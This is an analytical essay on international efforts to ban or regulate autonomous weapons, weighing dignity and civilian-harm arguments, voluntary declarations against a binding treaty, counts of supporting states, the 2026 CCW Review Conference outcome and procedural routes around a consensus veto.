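Anti-personnel mines are a closer comparison than shells, and the coalition cites the ban on them as a precedent. However, the ICRC attributes that ban to the mines' indiscriminate effects. The precedent shows that a treaty can distinguish people from objects, but not that dignity is a good reason to do so. Baker argues that the laws of war focus almost exclusively on physical harm. Human Rights Watch points instead to the Martens clause, a provision in several treaties that protects people under "the principles of humanity" where no specific rule applies.

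Baker also expects many weapons to switch between autonomous and remote-controlled modes, so outsiders often could not tell whether a killing had violated anyone's dignity. The dead man's family, for example, might never learn whether a guard had pressed a button. Baker accepts that a hidden violation is still a violation, so this makes the ban harder to enforce more than it weakens the argument for it. He also mentions the charge that dignity is a distinctly Western idea. That charge fits Heyns poorly, since he based one version of his argument on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights.

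Some supporters of a ban share part of this scepticism. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), Amanda Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but so do other weapons and technologies. She advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. Robert Sparrow concludes in *Robots and respect* that the theoretical foundations of the case against autonomous weapons are weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but still sufficient to justify a prohibition.

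### The frightened soldier

A machine might also kill fewer civilians than a soldier would. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons could aim more accurately and would not need to protect themselves. For example, an autonomous gun on a tower can hold fire in situations where a nervous sentry may shoot at a noise.

Human Rights Watch replies that machines lack compassion as well as fear, and so lack the natural human resistance to killing. The ICRC points to recent high-technology wars, which it says have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians. Even if both are right, a particular weapon might still do better than a particular soldier. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn that if the case against these weapons is that they cannot tell civilians from combatants, the weapons become acceptable once they can. Rosert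 and Sauer want campaigners to put dignity first.

That makes the case more durable, but it also means that supporters of the ban could have to accept more civilian deaths. If the perimeter gun killed two civilians a year where sentries killed five, they would have to say that avoiding this way of killing was worth three more deaths a year. The coalition rarely addresses this directly in its public arguments.

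The comparison with a frightened sentry is somewhat unfair, though. A guard who fires by remote control from a bunker, using the same thermal camera, is in no more danger than the gun. Software could also warn the guard that a figure looks like a child. This arrangement keeps most of the claimed advantage and is legal under the coalition's proposal. Autonomy adds speed, smaller crews and the ability to work without a radio link. That ability matters little at a depot with a cable but a great deal for a drone under jamming, so the objection is more serious for the drone.

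### The tank and its crew

The coalition's line may look arbitrary from the victims' point of view. The treaty would ban the perimeter gun, which kills one person, but permit a drone that destroys a tank and may kill four people, none of whom it recognises as human. Brehm concedes that many of her objections apply equally to weapons aimed at objects, though she thinks such weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances.

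The coalition answers that the profile for a tank was not designed to target people. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, this answer does little to protect the crew's dignity. The legal argument better explains the distinction between targeting tanks and targeting people. A tank remains a military object whatever its crew is doing, while a person can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. Soldiers can also stop matching a tank's profile by climbing out, but they can't stop matching a profile based on body heat.

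This defence works for tanks and warships but not for pick-up trucks and motorcycles, which both civilians and fighters use. The ban would not protect these vehicles, so an army could stop targeting people and target the motorcycles they ride, with much the same results. To close that gap, the treaty would need a separate limit on which objects can be targeted, such as the ICRC's restriction to objects that are military by nature.

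### Missing from the Geneva text

In 2023, Austria and Palestine both proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, according to *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023), a briefing by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recorded that some participants again asked for an explicit ban in consultations before the expert group's March 2026 session, but it was not added to the text. In its August 2026 briefing, Stop Killer Robots told governments that states "have not addressed" anti-personnel autonomous weapons in Geneva, and urged them to do so once negotiations began.

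The following month the expert group also removed the text's reference to ethical considerations, on which much of the case for this ban depends. In November, states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that an earlier draft of that decision included the words "prohibitions and restrictions", which were removed at about 3:30 a.m. after Russia reportedly objected.

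## Why van Rooijen says voluntary rules are not enough

States in Geneva also left open whether the new instrument would be binding. Van Rooijen had addressed that question in her speech to diplomats on 12 May 2025, which Stop Killer Robots published. She said that voluntary norms and non-binding declarations "could be useful interim steps, but they are not enough".

Van Rooijen presented the need for a treaty as a principle common to the 29 submissions she was summarising. That goes a little further than her own summary, in which industry's views varied and a number of its representatives wanted clearer international standards, not necessarily a treaty. She plainly wants a treaty herself, but in her message in the coalition's 2025 annual report she also supports other ways of setting norms if they help towards one. So she accepts guidelines as a step towards a treaty, but objects when governments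 offer them as the end point.

### What a declaration leaves out

REAIM is a series of summits on "responsible AI in the military domain". When the third one met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) dismissed the expected outcome as "unenforceable guidelines" and called for laws instead. It also objects that guidelines set no red lines and leave states free to deploy autonomous weapons.

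States that endorse the US political declaration of 2023 undertake to test their military AI, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee high-stakes uses and keep the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves. Much of this overlaps with the coalition's positive obligations, but the declaration bans no weapon. A state could install the perimeter gun from the depot example without breaking any of these promises, as long as it tested the gun thoroughly and trained the guards well. Building version C of the loitering munition, whose crew cannot set a boundary, would be hard to reconcile with the declaration, but the state would face only embarrassment for breaking a voluntary promise.

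The complaint that voluntary rules are unenforceable is the weakest, because treaties are hard to enforce too. No international police force inspects drones, and the coalition concedes that outsiders can hardly verify how autonomous a weapon is. A treaty's main advantage is that it can impose duties within each country. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, for example, requires its parties to destroy their stockpiles, report every year and punish violations under their own criminal law. These duties give a procurement official a reason to refuse an order and a court grounds to convict. A protocol on autonomous weapons would do the same only if states wrote such duties into it.

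### Whether existing law is enough

The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November 2026 that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The paper is summarised in an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The United States says that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians when armies use it properly. It prefers a non-binding document because states could revise it as technology and military practice change, and could apply it without waiting for ratification.

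The ICRC agrees that humanitarian law already restricts autonomous weapons, but says that the law "does not provide all the answers". So the ICRC and the United States disagree about how large the gaps in the law are, and their size varies with the weapon.

An army that fired version C of the munition into an area with civilians would very probably break the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks. A ban would mainly add limits on building and storing the weapon, a useful but modest change. Version B, with its six-hour flight over two towns, is less clear. Existing law requires precautions but doesn't specify how large an area or how long a flight is too much, and a treaty could at least specify which limits commanders have to set. A carefully run perimeter gun might comply with the current law of war, so anyone who thinks it should still be illegal needs a new rule. The American argument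 is therefore fairly strong against the coalition's ban on uncontrollable weapons but weak against its ban on weapons that target people, where it amounts to denying that there is anything to fix.

The expert group's record gives some support to the ICRC. In a working paper that 日本時事新聞 describes, the ICRC observed that the group could not agree on the substance of prohibitions or restrictions and mostly reaffirmed general principles. If the law were already clear, states should have found it easier to write down what it forbids, although some may not have wanted to. The ICRC also argues that new rules would spare developers costly redesigns, because they would know earlier what they may build.

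The American timetable gives little reason to think that voluntary rules would come much faster than a treaty. The United States proposed finishing a first version of its non-binding text by the end of 2029. Seven states that wanted a treaty (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed having a draft protocol ready in 2027. Ratification would take longer. A CCW protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, and the one on blinding lasers took almost three years from its adoption in 1995. At that pace, a protocol adopted in late 2027 might take effect in 2030, soon after the American text. This assumes that the negotiators would meet their deadline, and drafting on this subject has seldom gone quickly.

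### A treaty without the major powers

A more serious objection is that a treaty might bind only states already inclined to show restraint. 日本時事新聞 makes this argument from Japan's position. If China, Russia, North Korea and the United States stayed outside a protocol, Japan would take on duties while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated. The article says there is some sense in the Japanese government's preference, stated in 2024, for "effective" rules that all the relevant countries accept over legally binding ones.

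Voluntary rules have not reliably won those countries' support, however. China endorsed the call to action from the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the blueprint from the second, in Seoul in 2024. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the document from A Coruña. A government that wants no constraints, or that has lost interest in the process, may reject even a non-binding text.

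Binding rules don't always keep major powers from joining, either. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, including the United States, Russia and China, and states agreed to it before anyone had used such lasers widely. The comparison makes the coalition's case look slightly stronger than it is, because armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much. A drone that can still find its target when the enemy jams its radio link is worth much more to them.

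### The landmine precedent

Supporters of humanitarian disarmament often argue that a treaty stigmatises a weapon so strongly that even states outside the treaty change their behaviour. Their usual example is the ban on anti-personnel mines, which supports their argument better than sceptics admit, though the ban has been losing force.

The United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, yet it has barely used them since the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty does not fully explain this restraint, because the United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. The campaign against mines was already under way by then, so some of the stigma may have come from the campaign. In late 2024, however, the United States approved supplying the mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the ban. Russia, another state outside the treaty, has laid mines in Ukraine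 on a vast scale, and stigma does not seem to have restrained it.

Then Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia. ThePrint attributed the withdrawals to Russian threats and listed them among the difficulties surrounding the Geneva talks. They are bad news for van Rooijen's proposal, because autonomous weapons are likely to appeal to the same kind of state, one with a small army and a large, hostile neighbour that has not signed.

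The withdrawals also show how a treaty differs from a political declaration, which a government can simply stop following. Each government had to give six months' notice, explain itself publicly and keep to the ban in the meantime. A state at war when the six months expire remains bound until the war ends, which helps to explain why Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty rather than leaving it. The landmine treaty did not stop frightened governments from changing course, but it made doing so slower and more awkward.

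### Counting the supporters

*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes van Rooijen as saying that "the vast majority of states worldwide" favour a binding instrument. She said only about a dozen oppose it, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Her coalition counts 130 supporters. Several other published totals measure different things.

The narrowest total is the 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, for which Brazil spoke in September 2025, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch put the number of states backing a move to negotiations at 76. The widest total comes from the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which voted on 29 October 2026 for a resolution urging the CCW's parties to proceed to negotiations on an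 instrument.

| Date | What the states supported | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | Negotiations based on the expert group's text | 42 |
| August 2026 | The same | Over 70, of which 66 were CCW parties |
| September 2026 | Moving to negotiations | 76, of which 70 were CCW parties |
| October 2026 | The General Assembly committee's resolution | 163, with 5 against and 9 abstaining |
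| November 2026 | A binding instrument, by the coalition's worldwide count | 130 |
| November 2026 | A binding instrument, by the coalition's count midway through the Review Conference | 98 |

The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. It is probably lower than 130 because many of the coalition's supporters are not parties to the CCW or did not take a position at that meeting.

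Support for a treaty is narrower than the 163 votes for the resolution, since at least 33 of those states are not among the 130 that the coalition counts as backing a binding instrument. Only the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against the resolution, and China abstained. But Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, relays Politico's report that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye, none of which had opposed the resolution, also resisted binding rules in Geneva three weeks later. By the coalition's count, van Rooijen's "vast majority" is fair for a binding instrument in general, but far fewer states have said they are ready to start negotiating one on the existing text.

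### The Review Conference

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Stop Killer Robots had asked for a mandate to negotiate a legal instrument within one year. It argued that states should now settle their remaining differences in negotiations instead of further discussions. The seven states' proposal was close to that mandate.

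According to Stanciuc, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, kept out observers including the European Union and blocked formal negotiations all week. The other delegations negotiated informally to get around its veto. The final document shows that the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, 日本時事新聞 found, but it does not name who objected. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. In the last hours, supporters of binding rules, including Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, softened their demands. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that these countries had feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

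The table compares it with the main proposals, using the details in 日本時事新聞.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| The seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
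| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The key verb in the decision is "elaborate", but the coalition wanted "negotiate". The experts are to set out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states can implement it, and to consider whether the law needs further development. Their 2028 report must also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group works by consensus, so any state can block that recommendation.

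ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could take a more pessimistic view. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

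The coalition's description is accurate when the mandate is compared with what the coalition asked for in August. But the mandate is slightly stronger than the previous one, from 2023, because the experts now have to write the instrument itself and not only "a set of elements of an instrument". The United States did not get the non-binding form or the five-year timetable it wanted either. Whether this counts as progress depends mostly on the experts' next sessions, in March and from late August to early September 2027, and on whether Russia lets them work.

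### Going around the veto

In its August briefing, Stop Killer Robots pointed out that Article 8 of the CCW offers a way to start negotiations without consensus:

1. A party, or a group of parties, sends the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol.
2. The Secretary-General asks all the parties for their views.
3. If a majority agree, which currently means 65 of the 128, the Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference. All states may attend, including those outside the CCW.

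The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counted in September would be enough, with five to spare, so the plan would fail if six of them preferred to keep working by consensus. A state can endorse negotiations in a joint statement and still hesitate to help force a conference on the United States and Russia. The statement that Brazil delivered for the 42, which Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) also submitted as a working paper, invited *all* parties to support negotiations within the CCW. In November, several leading supporters showed that they would rather compromise than leave without a deal.

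Even if the conference met, the same obstacle might stop it from adopting a protocol. Article 8 sets no voting rule for the conference. It requires states to adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia, which could attend, would surely argue that this gives it a veto. Supporters could reply that the 1980 conference chose its own procedure and that a new one may do so too. But states also adopted the later CCW protocols by consensus, so past practice gives supporters little help. The coalition's briefing explains how 65 parties could start the negotiations but doesn't cover how states would adopt the resulting protocol.

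States could avoid the problem by negotiating a treaty outside the CCW. Canada led the process that produced the landmine treaty, and Norway led a similar one on cluster munitions, both after the CCW had failed to agree on a ban. Amnesty International called for "an external process" on the same model after an earlier round of Geneva talks ended without agreement. The General Assembly could also convene a treaty conference by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained that some states had weakened that year's resolution on autonomous weapons and so kept the Assembly from mandating negotiations.

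The choice of forum probably matters a great deal for the content of the treaty, although the August briefing says it matters less than making a start. Outside the CCW, willing states could include the ban on weapons that target people and extend the rules to policing, neither of which states have agreed to in Geneva. But they would also give up the one forum in which the United States, Russia and China have accepted a ban on a new weapon before it spread. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.
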